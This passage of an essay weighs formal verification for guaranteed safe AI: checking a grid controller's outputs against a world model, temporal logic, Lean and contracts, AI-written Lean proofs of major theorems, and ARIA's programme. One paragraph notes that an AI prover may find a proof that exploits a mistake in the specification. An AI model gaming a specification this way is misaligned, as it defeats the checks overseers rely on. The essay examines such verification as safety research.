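Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that their framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, or working out directly what could go wrong. This is probably right for a chatbot, but engineers already have good equations for a power grid and could reuse one model to check many controllers, which makes the effort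 of building it easier to justify.

The objection that frontier AI models are too large to verify is weaker, because guaranteed safe AI doesn't require verifying the neural network. The verifier can check each output instead. If the controller proposes a schedule for tomorrow's power stations, the verifier needs the schedule and the grid model, not the neural network's weights. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, makes the related point in a comment on Dickson's post that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. Checking outputs works when they are plans with limited effects, but not for a general-purpose assistant, whose outputs affect the world mostly through what people do after reading them.

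### Lean, temporal logic and contracts

Engineers can already write much of the blackout rule without category theory. In probabilistic temporal logic, a limit on the total risk is

$$P_{\le 0.03}\,[\,F^{\le 365}\ \text{blackout}\,]$$

which means that the probability of a blackout within 365 daily steps is at most 3%. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can test formulas of this kind. To limit the net increase, engineers can calculate the probability with and without the controller and subtract. To limit new blackouts, they need a combined model with both copies of the grid and one shared source of weather. Properties that compare several runs of a system are called hyperproperties, and some extended logics can express them. But temporal logic is for stating what a model must do, so it gives little help with building the model from parts.

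Contracts cover some of that gap. The forecaster's promise and the scheduler's assumption form a contract, and languages such as Dafny let programmers write contracts for software and prove that the code obeys them. A language designed for a single job can go further. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the written standards for network messages into a small formal language called 3D, and a verified compiler turns the result into code. 3DGen has produced verified programs for reading 20 standard message formats.

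Using Lean does not rule out a categorical approach, because people can write categorical definitions in it. The alternative to that approach is to describe the grid directly in Lean, without a general theory of how models fit together. The bound of 0.03 would then have a short proof in ordinary probability. But power engineers would have to learn Lean or trust someone else's translation of their model.

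All these tools have a much longer track record than categorical ones, so the case for using category theory depends on specifications that span several modelling languages, as the blackout rule does.

### When AI writes the proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers needed about a day to certify it.

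People had to read the statement of the theorem, but not the 17 million lines of the Lean proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists automated checks of all 175,187 modules, and one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Experts had already vetted a formal version of the statement, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes. The volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved.

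That last check is necessary. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Lean blog, Xena, examines OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard says that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

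AI provers weaken one argument for categorical structure. Proving things about parts separately is attractive because proving them about a whole system used to take too much work. If an AI can write millions of lines of proof and a computer can check them in half an hour, engineers might put the entire grid model in Lean and ask for a single proof. If they replaced the forecaster, the AI could write a new proof. It could also prove each translation between modelling languages sound separately. The Riemann hypothesis isn't the only example. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

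But AI provers make it more important that people can read specifications. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines of Lean on top of well-tested definitions, and mathematicians have studied it for more than 160 years. A specification for a grid depends on a world model that might be thousands of lines long and would change whenever someone built a power line. An AI that searches hard for a proof may also find one that exploits a mistake in the specification, as with the empty list. Even in pure mathematics, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

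The case for readable specifications is the stronger one, because a faster prover can't correct a wrong specification. But a specification doesn't have to be categorical to be readable, since people can also read a well-organised Lean file or a set of contracts one part at a time. Category theory could add a theorem that checking the parts and their connections is enough, like the one Capucci and Myers proved for stability. To test whether this helps in practice, researchers could plant errors in a grid model, give some engineers a categorical version and others a version in Lean or Modelica, and count the errors each group finds.

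### Ranking the uses

The plausible uses differ widely in how much evidence supports them. From most to least, they are:

| Use | Present evidence |
|---|---|
| Giving exact meaning to probabilistic world models | Correctness theorems for working systems such as GenJAX, with measured speeds |
| Checking a large model in pieces | Large speedups over strong rivals on some benchmarks, and failures on others |
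| Catching mismatches when people join models | Working software (StockFlow and CatColab), but no count of errors avoided |
| Combining certificates, and limiting the error from simplifying a model | Theorems with no use yet in a deployed AI system |
| A common language for an entire safety case | A research plan and some of the software |
| Defining harm for a general-purpose AI | None |

Category theory's contribution is clearest in probabilistic world models, so they come first. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that recent advances in probabilistic programming, including methods for differentiating averages, may be key to learning world models from data. Checking models in pieces has produced more impressive measured results, but its faster algorithms don't use category theory.

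The common language is the most ambitious use with any evidence behind it, and work on it has narrowed. Baez reports in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* that ARIA has separated all but a few of its theory teams from the main project, which keeps a "categorical core" of software and the double operadic theory of systems. Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* describes an earlier attempt to build world models for AI safety from Petri nets. The team behind that attempt started a company for the first phase of ARIA's programme, and the company now has a two-year grant to study machine-generated proofs.
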